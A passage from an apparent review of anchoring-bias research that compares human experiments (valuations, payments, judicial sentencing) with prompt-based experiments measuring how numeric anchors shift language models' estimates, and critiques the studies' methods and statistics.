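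The other detail comes from the group that rated the pain twice, once before the wheel and once after. The 19 people who said that the 8 had influenced them showed no reliable change between their two ratings. Their ratings were higher than those of the people who said no, but may well have been higher from the beginning. Nineteen people are too few to rule out a small shift, but it looks as though at least some of them attributed to the wheel a rating they had given before seeing it.

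### Whether basic anchoring is reliable

People are also wrong to deny that the number influenced them only if it did. Wilson and colleagues found a reliable effect, but the evidence for basic anchoring since 1996 has been mixed. Brewer and Chapman titled their 2002 paper *The Fragile Basic Anchoring Effect*, and researchers now widely agree that anchoring is largest when people deliberately consider the anchor.

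The weakest form of exposure is a number that happens to be nearby. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that people gave higher estimates of an American football player's chance of making a tackle behind the line when his shirt number was 94 than when it was 54. In another of their studies, 207 people estimated what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States rather than Europe. The mean estimate was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17 (*d* = 0.30).

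In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the phone study with 6,826 people. The mean estimates were 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17 (*d* = 0.04), a difference that could easily be chance. Critcher and Gilovich had used paper questionnaires so that the numbers on a keyboard would not interfere. Among the 1,112 people at the 11 sites where the replication also used paper, the P97 estimates were very slightly lower than the P17 estimates.

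Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, also found no reliable effect in three studies of price estimates. Standard anchoring tasks did produce robust effects, so the participants were probably not just inattentive or unusually resistant to anchors. The researchers suggest that anchoring happens only when people have to think explicitly about the anchor.

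Selective publication may explain why the earlier studies looked convincing. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a reanalysis on the Replication Index blog, estimates that only about 6% of tests of such anchors should give a significant result, although 73% of the published tests did. After correcting for this bias, it estimates an effect close to zero. An earlier meta-analysis of largely the same studies gave a corrected estimate of *d* = 0.40, and the reanalysis attributes the difference mainly to how the meta-analysis coded them. The reanalysis does find strong evidence in one study of 1,477 sales at a classic car auction, where the price of the previous car affected the price of the next. But bidders pay close attention to auction prices, and they may learn something about the market from the previous price.

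None of this directly contradicts Wilson and colleagues, whose students had to copy and inspect the number. Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021), in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, came closer to that procedure. They showed people in Japan either 150 or 25 in a blurred font, asked what the number was, and then asked them to estimate the average weight of Czechs. In the first experiment, the median estimate was 68 kg after 150 and 65 kg after 25. In the second, it was 60 kg after 150 and 65 kg after 25, the opposite of an anchoring effect. Neither difference was reliable.

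These null results don't rule out an effect. Onuki and colleagues chose groups of about 30 people to detect an effect of *r* = 0.30. In the physicians experiment, the effects without a comparison question ranged from small to 0.29, so their study could easily have missed effects of that size. Onuki and colleagues' participants also knew roughly what people weigh, whereas the students in Virginia had little idea how many physicians were in the phone book.

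*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the published version of the large meta-analysis, reports a large average effect across the literature (0.83 standard deviations), but finds evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is incidental or random. A participant who says that a number in the background made no difference is therefore quite likely to be right. The evidence against such denials is stronger when participants had to compare the number with the quantity they were estimating, because the effect is far better established in that case.

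### What estate agents said about the listing price

In a 1987 study of house valuations, Northcraft and Neale asked people what they had considered instead of asking them to rate influence. They gave estate agents and business students the same house to value, with a listing price of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900. The actual listing price was $74,900, so the false prices were about 4% or 12% away from it.

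In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman reports similar anchoring indexes for the agents (0.41) and the students (0.48), who had no experience in the property business. He says the students conceded that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents denied it and took pride in their ability to ignore it. According to Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (1993), about one in ten agents named the listing price among their top three considerations.

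The agents may have been less willing than the students to admit that the seller's figure influenced them, rather than less aware of it. An agent's valuation is supposed to be an independent judgment of what a house is worth, so admitting to having relied on the seller's figure could look like incompetence, while the students had no professional reputation to protect.

Agents were asked for only three considerations, which also limits what we can learn from their answers. An agent could have used the listing price but left it out because location, condition and recent sales ranked higher. If anchoring works through selective accessibility, an agent could also sincerely name the house's attractive features and leave out the high price that brought them to mind.

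The listing price was an informative anchor, so someone who raised a valuation because the seller was asking more, and said so, would have made no obvious mistake. The study is good evidence that people can leave a relevant number out of their stated reasons even though it affects their judgments as a group. It cannot show that they would treat an irrelevant number the same way, since they would have even less reason to call it a consideration.

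### Comparing individual people's reports with their estimates

To check whether a person's denial is true, a researcher would need to know how far the anchor moved that person's estimate. Some studies try to measure this by giving everyone several anchored questions and scoring each answer. A common score is the distance between the estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor. If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, an estimate of 5.1 scores 0.9, and an estimate of 5.6 scores 0.4. The person who said 5.6 appears to have stayed closer to the anchor, but might have given the same estimate without seeing it.

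Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, used 41 studies with 9,825 participants to examine how well scores like these agree with each other. If some people were consistently more susceptible than others, people who scored high on one question should tend to score high on the next. The average correlation between questions was only about 0.13. The scores that agreed better mostly also tracked whether people gave large numbers in general, so they may not have been measuring anchoring.

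Low reliability limits any comparison between measured susceptibility to anchoring and what people say about themselves in general. The typical study in the collection had six questions. With an average correlation of 0.13 between questions, the standard formula for combining them gives a total score with a reliability of about 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. Even if people knew exactly how susceptible they were, their self-descriptions would correlate with the measured score at about 0.68 at most (the square root of 0.46). Imperfect self-descriptions would correlate much less. A low correlation would therefore be hard to interpret, because it might result from unreliable measurement rather than poor self-knowledge.

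Some people might still be able to report the anchor's effect on a single estimate accurately, even though agreement between questions is low. A person might be strongly influenced when guessing the length of a river and not at all when guessing the speed of a cat, and know it both times. But the scores can't verify such a report, for the same reason they can't show what the person with the 5.6 would have said without the anchor.

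Researchers could ask for an estimate before showing the anchor, as they do in studies of advice-taking. Röseler and colleagues note that how far people move towards the advice is a reliable measure. But the first estimate becomes an anchor too. Someone who barely moves may be resisting the new number or sticking to their earlier one, as may have happened when Lewinson and Katz asked people to rate Steve's pain a second time.

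Research on choices shows that person-by-person comparisons can work under better conditions. In the studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options that differed in several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, and people knew their own weights considerably better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

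People are evidently aware of some of the things that affect their judgments. But they mean to take an attribute such as price into account when choosing, and can attend to it as they do so. Most people who see a random number before an estimate do not intend to use it. The choice studies also made it possible to estimate each person's weights from their behaviour, which a single anchored estimate does not.

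## Experiments that put anchors in prompts and measure models' estimates

Asking a language model the same question with different anchors measures how far the anchor moves its answer, but not whether the answer should have moved.

The first experiments gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) altered prompts and mainly recorded how much a model's accuracy on a task dropped, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). A drop in accuracy does not show how far an estimate moved towards the anchor. Nguyen (2024) tested models on five financial questions. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, report that neither of Nguyen's two debiasing instructions worked consistently across models, while another group found GPT-4 fairly resistant to cognitive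 biases on medical questions.

Later experiments still differ in which answers they compare. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the model estimates a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale, either directly or after comparing it with a given number. Any difference between the two answers counts as anchoring. But the second prompt adds a comparison task as well as a number, and either could change the answer. Using prompts that are identical except for a high or low anchor avoids this problem.

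Models have also been trained on text about the famous experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) asks models the United Nations question with the original anchors, 10 and 65, then reuses that pair for other questions. It also tries less familiar pairs that are 55 points apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible numbers, rather than sampled answers, and checks whether their probability-weighted average is higher after the high anchor.

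### Forecasts with a hint

Lou and Sun took 62 questions from the mobile game that Yasseri and Reher had used to test people. Each prompt contained a question and a background hint. Two of the three versions added a second hint with either a low or a high number, and the control version did not. Lou and Sun ran every version 30 times on GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a setting that allows answers to vary between runs. The prompt asked for an "educated guess" because GPT-4 sometimes refused to make a prediction.

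In 42 questions, the further hints were facts, such as a share's low and high price on an earlier day. In 12, they were what Lou and Sun call expert hints, which are forecasts attributed to members of the game's staff. The last eight also had factual hints, but their background hint was of little use in answering the question.

The table has one question of each kind. It gives the model's mean answer after the high hint minus its mean answer after the low one.

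| Question | Low and high hint | Gap between hints | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share price next Tuesday (dollars) | Last Tuesday's low, 326.00, and high, 343.55 | 17.55 | 4.20 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
| Temperature in Ottawa on Sunday (°F) | Staff forecasts of 60 and 76 | 16 | 12.69 | 15.33 | 13.80 |
| Upvotes for a post on the site Reddit | Fewest and most for the last ten posts, 510 and 628 | 118 | −20 | −565 | −5,685 |

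GPT-4's anchoring index averaged about 0.45 across the questions, compared with 0.61 for people. Lou and Sun conclude that people are more easily influenced, but the gap could have other causes. The prompt warned the models that hints might not be relevant, which could have lowered their index. The questions also date from 2018, years before GPT-4's training, so the model may have seen some of the answers.

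The average also hides a large difference between factual hints and staff forecasts. The gap between GPT-4's mean answers, divided by the gap between the hints, averaged about 0.25 for the 42 factual questions and about 0.88 for the 12 with forecasts. On the forecast questions, the models came close to copying the staff member's number, and on two of those questions GPT-4's mean answers were exactly as far apart as the forecasts.

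In the eight questions that Lou and Sun label "irrelevant", only the background hint was irrelevant. For the Reddit question, the hint was the forum's number of subscribers. The anchors were the fewest and most upvotes for the last ten posts, which were the most useful information in the prompt. These questions therefore do not test whether models resist irrelevant anchors.

The models' answers on these eight questions showed no consistent effect, most likely because of noise. When GPT-4 was given only the subscriber count, its estimates of the upvotes had a standard deviation of about 3,100. If its anchored answers varied as much, the difference between two averages of 30 runs would have a standard error of about 800 upvotes, which could easily hide an effect of 118. On three of the eight questions, though, GPT-4's mean answers moved by about 90% or more of the gap between the anchors.

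Noise also complicates Lou and Sun's conclusion that stronger models are more anchored. Across the other 54 questions and three models, they count 11 cases out of 162 in which the answers did not move in the anchor's direction (the signs in their results suggest a few more). Most of these came from GPT-3.5, so they describe anchoring as weaker in that model. GPT-3.5 was less consistent, but on about two-thirds of the factual questions its mean answers moved further towards the anchors than GPT-4's did.

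### The SynAnchors questions

Huang and colleagues created SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that includes numbers unrelated to what is being asked, so it can test how models respond to irrelevant numbers in a way that forecasts with useful hints can't. They drafted questions with the model DeepSeek-R1, checked and filtered them by hand, and looked for facts that models were unlikely to have memorised.

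Sixty of the questions use the standard comparison procedure. In one, the experimenters ask the model how much water the world's avocado growers use each year, and whether the figure is higher or lower than 3.65 billion cubic metres (or 10.85 billion in the high version). The model must reply with just "Higher" or "Lower". The experimenters then repeat the question in the same conversation and ask for a number. They treat 6.9 billion cubic metres as the correct answer.

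The other 40 questions test basic anchoring. For example, one prompt states that the number of socks in your drawer is 939, then asks how many billion trees there are in the Amazon rainforest. The accepted answer is 390 billion. The control version omits the sentence about socks.

Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored if it passes two tests. For the comparison questions, the answers after the high and low anchors must differ reliably (*p* < 0.05), and the anchoring index must be above 0.4, which is about the bottom of the range they give for people. A question with a lower index does not count, however reliable the difference, so the published shares can understate how many questions the anchor affected.

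The tests with unrelated numbers use only one anchor, so Huang and colleagues measure the size of the effect differently. They pair each answer given after the anchor with one given without it, and calculate the difference as a percentage of the unanchored answer. They require the average difference to exceed 20% and the answers to again differ reliably.

They ran most models 100 times on each version of each question. The table gives the share of questions that counted as anchored.

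| Model | Mean index, comparison questions | Anchored by comparison questions | Anchored by unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
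| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The last two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, write out their reasoning before they answer and had the lowest shares overall, at 25% and 22%. For comparison questions, though, they differed little from GPT-4o, which was anchored on 22 of the 60 questions, compared with 20 for Qwen3 and 19 for DeepSeek-R1. The contrast between small and large models is much clearer for unrelated numbers, which anchored the two smallest models on more than 60% of questions.

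Some of the small models' results are based on few questions because the models often failed to give a usable number. Judging from the percentages, only two comparison questions yielded enough answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, 26 from Falcon3-7B and 29 from Phi-3.5-mini.

Huang and colleagues say that most of the models anchor at least as strongly as people, whose index they put at 0.4 to 0.6. Their figures don't support this very well. Five of the 11 models had a mean index below 0.4, and only two were above 0.6, both by a small margin.

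### What counts as anchored

In scoring SynAnchors, Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of the index because some models' estimates moved away from the anchor on a few questions. A large move away from the anchor therefore also counts as anchoring.

Another weakness of the measure for unrelated numbers is that ordinary variation between runs can inflate it. Suppose a model says that the Amazon has 300 billion trees in half its runs and 500 billion in the other half, whatever it has read about socks. If the experimenters pair its answers at random, the average difference is about 27%, above the 20% threshold. The test for a reliable difference would usually reject this question. But if the sentence about socks had a small real effect, the question could pass both tests even though that effect alone was far below 20%.

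The control prompt for the unrelated numbers omits the whole sentence, not just the number. A model might change its answer after any odd remark about socks, whatever number it contained. Testing a version with 20 socks would separate the effect of the number from that of the remark.

These problems probably inflate the results for small models more than for large ones, because small models' answers tend to vary more. They don't undermine the low figures, because the measure is more likely to overcount anchoring than to undercount it. Qwen3-235B, for example, was anchored by an unrelated number on just two of 40 questions.

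The anchors in the comparison questions lie between half and twice the accepted answer, and the prompt doesn't say that they are random, so a model could reasonably treat them as hints. When Jhang checked the 60 comparison questions for another experiment, 19 had no factual answer, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket. Three had ambiguous units or quantities, and two had clearly questionable answers.

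### Identical numbers from a random or a reliable source

Jhang used 30 of the remaining questions and wrote 20 more for the comparison of identical numbers labelled random or reliable. Jhang published the plan and the planned analyses in October 2026, before the main data collection.

In the new results, Jhang describes the average index for random numbers as small in both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's index was not reliably above zero, and nor was gpt-oss-120b's, which was 0.04. Because the anchors were a factor of 2.25 apart, an index of 0.04 means that gpt-oss-120b's two estimates typically differed by about 3%. Qwen3-8B's index was 0.95, which means that its higher estimate was typically more than double the lower one.

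These results don't rule out a small effect, which a test with 50 questions might miss. Jhang had dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash in advance because these models could already recall too many of the answers in a pilot. Six of the ten pilot questions came from SynAnchors, a question set meant to cover facts that models could not recall. A low index for these models may therefore mean only that they recalled the answers instead of estimating them.

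Qwen3-8B differed from the other models in size, and it was the only one that Jhang ran with its reasoning mode switched off. The index also depended on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20.

Qwen3-8B's high index for random numbers means that its estimates moved nearly all the way to a number the prompt described as unrelated, so the reliable source could hardly have had a larger effect. The description could have seemed doubtful, because the supposedly random number was always within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth, which made it a plausible answer. But moving that far would be justified only if a model disregarded the description almost completely.

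*AnchorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, as Jhang notes. In other experiments, it is harder to judge whether the number is relevant. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models rated pieces of work with or without information about an earlier score. The information reliably lowered the ratings given by seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell the most, by about 0.7 points. However, the prompt also presented the task as a revision, and the study does not separate the effect of the score from that of the other added text. An earlier score may also be real evidence about the quality of the work, in which case some movement towards it would be sensible.

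### Familiar facts and invented quantities

If recent models have low anchoring indexes because they know the answers, they should anchor strongly on questions whose answers they cannot know. Bose (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. Half the questions were about general knowledge, and the other half had the same structure but were about invented things, such as commodities that do not exist.

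On the general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0, so the model gave the answer it had learned regardless of the anchor. On the invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Each figure comes from 150 to 160 answers. Jhang's index of 0.04 for the same model fits the general-knowledge result, but the result for invented quantities shows that the model is not generally immune to anchors.

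Bose also varied whether the prompt stated that the model was taking part in a study of anchoring bias. This tests whether models imitate an effect described in their training data. In a version of Asch's conformity experiment, where other participants unanimously give a wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b never agreed with them unless the prompt named the experiment. When it was named, the model agreed on 83% of the trials that used Asch's original task of comparing lines.

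Naming the anchoring study had no such effect. The index stayed at 0 for familiar facts and rose only slightly for invented quantities, from 0.95 to 1.01. Telling the model to be sceptical and independent-minded slightly lowered the index for invented quantities, to 0.90 when the study was not named. Anchoring in this model seems to depend on whether the quantity is a familiar fact or an invented one, and very little on whether the prompt names the study.

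Only 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities were many orders of magnitude above the anchor. In these cases, the anchor was implausibly small and the model seems to have rejected it. These answers barely affect the median, but they would have made an average meaningless.

The experiment used a single model, so other models may not show such a sharp contrast. Bose cites a study in which Pagliaro tested eight models and found only weak anchoring on factual quantities. The wording of the prompt may matter too, since for most of the 11 biases in that study, it contributed more to the uncertainty than random variation between trials did.

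### When following the number is an error

Bose points out that when a quantity is invented, repeating the anchor may be the rational response, because there is no other information. This depends on whether the anchor carries any information.

A standard rule for combining two independent sources of evidence makes the point more precise. Someone with a guess of their own who then hears a number from another source should answer:

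estimate = *w* × number + (1 − *w*) × own guess

The weight *w* depends on how reliable each source is:

*w* = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (source's typical error)²]

If your own guess is typically off by 30 and the source is typically off by 10, then *w* is 900 ÷ (900 + 100), or 0.9, so it makes sense to move nine-tenths of the way from your guess to the source's number. If the high and low numbers come from equally reliable sources, a sensible judge's anchoring index would also equal *w*.

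The judge's own error is close to zero for a familiar fact, so *w* is close to zero however good the source is. When the quantity is invented, the judge's own error is very large, and *w* is close to 1 for any source with some reliability. Bose found both results, so they are compatible with the sensible use of an informative anchor.

A random number has no reliability, so its typical error is in effect infinite and *w* is zero, whatever the judge knows. Not knowing the answer is therefore a good reason to follow a reference book, but not a random-number generator. By this standard, Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 for random numbers is an error, and so is any shift that a number of socks causes in an estimate of the number of trees in the Amazon.

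Error is harder to define for an invented quantity, because there is no true value and repeating a random number is no less accurate than any other answer. The error would be giving different answers to the same question for no reason. The clearest test would combine Bose's invented quantities with Jhang's labels and check whether the index stays near 1 when the prompt says that a random-number generator produced the anchor.

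The staff forecasts in Lou and Sun's experiment fall between these cases. Moving about nine-tenths of the way to a forecast makes sense if the forecaster's typical error is about a third of the model's own. That might be a fair assumption about a meteorologist, but it is generous for an employee of a mobile game. The Ottawa forecasts were 16 degrees apart, so at least one was off by eight degrees or more. But each prompt contained only one forecast, so a model could not know that another staff member disagreed. GPT-4 probably trusted the source too much, although the high index alone does not establish this.

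The comparison questions in SynAnchors are similarly ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1's average index was 0.28, which is what someone following the rule would get if they thought the number in the question was a weak clue, with a typical error about 1.6 times that of their own estimate. Its result for unrelated numbers is better evidence of a mistake, because a clue about socks should get no weight. Unrelated numbers affected 15% of questions, about half the share affected in the comparison format.

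### Knowledge and confidence

Under the rule above, how far a judge should move depends on how large they think their own error is. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's estimate of its own error, but they can measure how much its answers vary when they repeat a question. Lou and Sun treat low variation as a sign of confidence. In 78 of 108 sets of control runs with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the answers was almost zero. GPT-3.5 was this consistent in about a quarter of its sets.

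The staff forecasts shifted both models' estimates, even though the models had answered consistently without them. On ten of the 12 questions with forecasts, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 30 times in the control condition, yet adding a forecast moved its answers most of the way to the new number. This suggests that consistency doesn't indicate confidence, or that confidence doesn't protect against anchors.

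In the Ottawa question, the background hint gave the previous Sunday's temperature as 68°F, and without a forecast GPT-4 answered 68 every time. When the prompt also contained a forecast, its answers changed with the forecast. This suggests that GPT-4 had answered consistently because the prompt contained one obvious number to repeat, not because it knew anything about Sunday's weather.

Lou and Sun checked whether the models were blindly copying the background hint. On the eight questions where this hint was little use, the models' answers varied widely, so their answers evidently depended on what the hint was about. GPT-4 seems to have copied the previous temperature because it was a reasonable forecast without better information.

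By contrast, when a model answers Bose's general-knowledge questions consistently, it must have learned the answers in training, because no hint supplies them. A new number therefore gives it no reason to change them. Predicting whether an anchor will move a model requires knowing both whether its unanchored answers agree with each other and whether they would stay the same if the background information in the prompt were changed or removed.

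This distinction may also explain why experiments have produced conflicting results about stronger models. Huang and colleagues asked mostly about facts, and larger models tend to know more of them. Lou and Sun asked about future events, where knowledge from training helps less and a recent price or a forecast is often the best available guide. A more capable model could therefore be less affected by anchors on factual questions but follow them more consistently when predicting future events.

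### Models and people with partial knowledge

Bose argues that people with partial knowledge rely partly on an anchor, and that gpt-oss-120b lacks this partial reliance. In the human experiments Bose uses for comparison, the anchoring index is about 0.49, roughly midway between the model's two extremes.

The experiment does not establish this difference, because it contained no questions of intermediate difficulty. The model either knew the answer or could not have known it. People's answers to such questions would probably show nearly the same extremes. Few people would change their answer for the number of days in a week after seeing a high anchor, and many might repeat a given number as the price of an imaginary metal. Bose acknowledges that to distinguish bias from sensible use of the anchor, the experiment would need questions whose answers the model knows to varying degrees.

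Other experiments suggest that models can respond partially to anchors. On more than half of Lou and Sun's factual questions, GPT-4's mean answers moved by 10% to 90% of the gap between the anchors. The Tesla question is typical, at about 25%. These means are taken over 30 runs, so the model might have copied the anchor in some runs and ignored it in others.

The same uncertainty applies to people's average of 0.49. In Wilson and colleagues' quiz-show experiment, the anchor affected only the students who said they knew little about the United Nations. Similarly, the anchor affected gpt-oss-120b's estimates when its knowledge was poor and had little or no effect when its knowledge was good.

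People and models differ in what they know. Most people have only a rough idea of the height of Mount Everest, so an anchor can move their answer within the range they find acceptable, but a model that has memorised the height has no such range. If the model has an anchoring index of zero on a question where people have an index of 0.5, the difference may reflect its better memory for facts rather than how it treats irrelevant numbers.

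Asking people and models identical questions is therefore a poor way to compare how susceptible they are to anchors. A better experiment would match the questions on how uncertain each group is, for instance by choosing quantities for which the typical error without an anchor is about 30% in both. People might then answer questions about mountains and rivers while models answered questions about the annual output of obscure factories. If the anchor came from a declared random draw, neither group would have a good reason to follow it, and any difference between their anchoring indexes would reflect susceptibility more than knowledge.

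## Anchors in negotiations, prices and prison sentences

Researchers have tested anchors on judgments that cost participants money or form part of their job, such as what to pay for a product, how long an offender's prison sentence should be, and what price to accept in a negotiation. With prices and sentences, the experimenter can make the anchor plainly irrelevant. This is harder in a negotiation, because an opening offer is usually a clue to what the other side will accept.

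### Social security digits and real purchases

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), used real purchases in their experiment with social security digits. They showed 55 students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at the price set by their digits, then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined which of the two answers counted, and students could end up buying one of the products, so a careless answer might have cost them money.

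Students whose digits were above the median named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others. The fifth of students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Each fifth contained only about 11 people, so these averages are rough. The students agreed much more on how to rank the products by value. For example, over 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball.

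Later results have been weaker, and the 2012 and 2020 studies found no effect. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. They describe the early evidence as strong and consistent, and the later effects as weaker and less consistent. The keyboard effect is therefore probably unusually large.

### Payment for listening to a noise

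The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth and been looking for clues, so Ariely and colleagues also tested something participants could judge for themselves, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. They played it for 30 seconds to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. Then, in each of nine rounds, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again.

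People asked for 40 cents on average after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.49 on the means. This gap did not shrink with practice. The high-anchor group earned less ($1.53, against $2.16) because they priced themselves out of more rounds.

Participants might have taken the 10 or 50 cents as a hint about the going rate. In the next experiment, 90 students instead considered a sum made by converting the first three digits of their social security number into dollars and cents. Those with digits above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55. Like participants in the 2012 and 2020 studies, these students named a price they would accept, so that feature alone cannot explain why those studies found no effect.

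The students also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their digits had no reliable effect on the ranking. The anchor seems to have changed the price they put on the noise without changing how unpleasant they found it. This fits the scale distortion theory, although one ranking by 90 people could easily miss a small change.

In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three amounts, yet those who had begun with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had begun with 10 cents asked for 45. Ariely and colleagues think that people try to stay consistent with the first price they name. If so, someone could truthfully explain their third price by referring to their earlier ones, without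 mentioning the anchor that influenced them.

Competition did not remove the effect either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups to be paid for listening, the average payment was 59 cents in groups that had considered a dollar and 8 cents in groups that had considered 10 cents. Bids converged within each group, but not between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups.

### Judges and random sentencing demands

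*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments in which German legal professionals read a realistic case file, saw a prosecutor's sentencing demand and chose a sentence. In one, a computer science student played the prosecutor in a rape case. Mussweiler and colleagues report that judges averaging more than 15 years' experience gave sentences almost eight months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12 months. This gives an anchoring index of about 0.35. Some samples in this research were small. The teaching site InThinking describes one experiment with only 19 young trial judges.

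A prosecutor's demand is normally an informative anchor, and even a student's demand might seem considered. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack therefore used a demand that the instructions said was random. Practising judges and prosecutors received the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, in which the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then gave their own sentence. Sentences were again longer after the higher demand.

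Participants might not have believed the instructions, so in a further study junior lawyers rolled dice and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports mean sentences of 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine, so the index was about 0.42.

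Afterwards, 79% of the junior lawyers said that the number was not relevant to their decision. The other 21% cannot account for the whole effect. If they were evenly split between the groups and all imposed the number of months the dice showed, they would have contributed 0.21 × 6 = 1.26 months to the difference of 2.53 months. The remaining lawyers would still have given sentences about 1.6 months longer after a nine.

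However, a lawyer might call a dice roll irrelevant because it should play no part in a sentence, and still suspect that it did. Englich suggests that some of the 21% may have answered "relevant" because they noticed that the number had influenced them, not because they approved of using it.

### How lawyers explained their decisions

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack repeated the dice procedure and asked participants to sort words as incriminating or exculpatory before choosing a sentence. Those who had rolled the high demand sorted the incriminating words faster than those who had rolled the low one. If the anchor brings incriminating facts to mind in this way, a judge could sincerely explain a harsh sentence by citing the defendant's conduct instead of the anchor.

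In another experiment that Englich reviews, the defence presented either strong or weak arguments. Participants could tell which arguments were strong, but the prosecutor's demand affected their sentences and the quality of the arguments had no detectable effect. A judge who gave a good argument as a reason might therefore be citing something they had noticed and valued but that had made little difference to the sentence.

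The most direct evidence about stated reasons comes from defence lawyers. They read the rape case with a prosecution demand of either 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence. Although their job was to oppose the prosecutor, they recommended longer sentences after the higher demand. When the researchers asked what strategy they had followed, none reported trying to adapt to the prosecutor. They mentioned countering the prosecution's case, asking for the lowest possible sentence, pressing for probation or seeking an acquittal.

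Englich concludes that the demand influenced the lawyers without their intending it or being aware of it. The answers are better evidence that the influence was unintended than that the lawyers were unaware of it, because the question was about strategy. A lawyer who had noticed the influence might not have considered it a strategy, and might not have wanted to admit following the other side. Some of the stated aims are also compatible with anchoring. For example, a lawyer could honestly try for the lowest possible sentence while the prosecutor's number changed which sentences seemed possible.

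Experienced criminal lawyers were more confident in their sentences than inexperienced ones, but just as strongly anchored. Across participants, confidence was unrelated to the size of the bias. These experiments used written cases, so they affected no real sentences. Englich also cites court files in which actual sentences followed prosecutors' requests, but prosecutors may have asked for longer sentences because the cases were more serious. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a meta-analysis of legal decisions by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, which found somewhat weaker effects in criminal than in civil cases.

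### A dice roll given to a decision model

Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice experiment for Jev, an AI model that returns choices, scores and probabilities instead of written text. They told Jev that two dice had totalled a number from 2 to 12, then described a shoplifting case. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from three to nine months. They collected 500 responses for each total.

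The mean sentence was 6.25 months after a total of three and 6.55 months after a total of nine. The difference was statistically reliable but only about an eighth as large as among the junior lawyers, with an anchoring index of about 0.05. Sentences fell slightly as the total went from two to four, then generally rose.

This does not show that Jev is less susceptible to anchoring than lawyers. The lawyers had to treat the dice number as the prosecutor's demand and compare it with a suitable sentence, whereas Jev only read about two dice. Jev's task therefore tested basic anchoring, which is weaker in people too. Jev also had low confidence in its ratings, and a model that spreads its probabilities over the whole scale will have an average near the middle, at six months, whatever the dice show. Jev writes no explanation to compare with the prison sentences it gives.

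### First offers between people

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) had people negotiate as buyers and sellers in three experiments. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and first offers strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that undercut the first offer, such as the opener's alternatives to a deal or the worst price the opener would accept.

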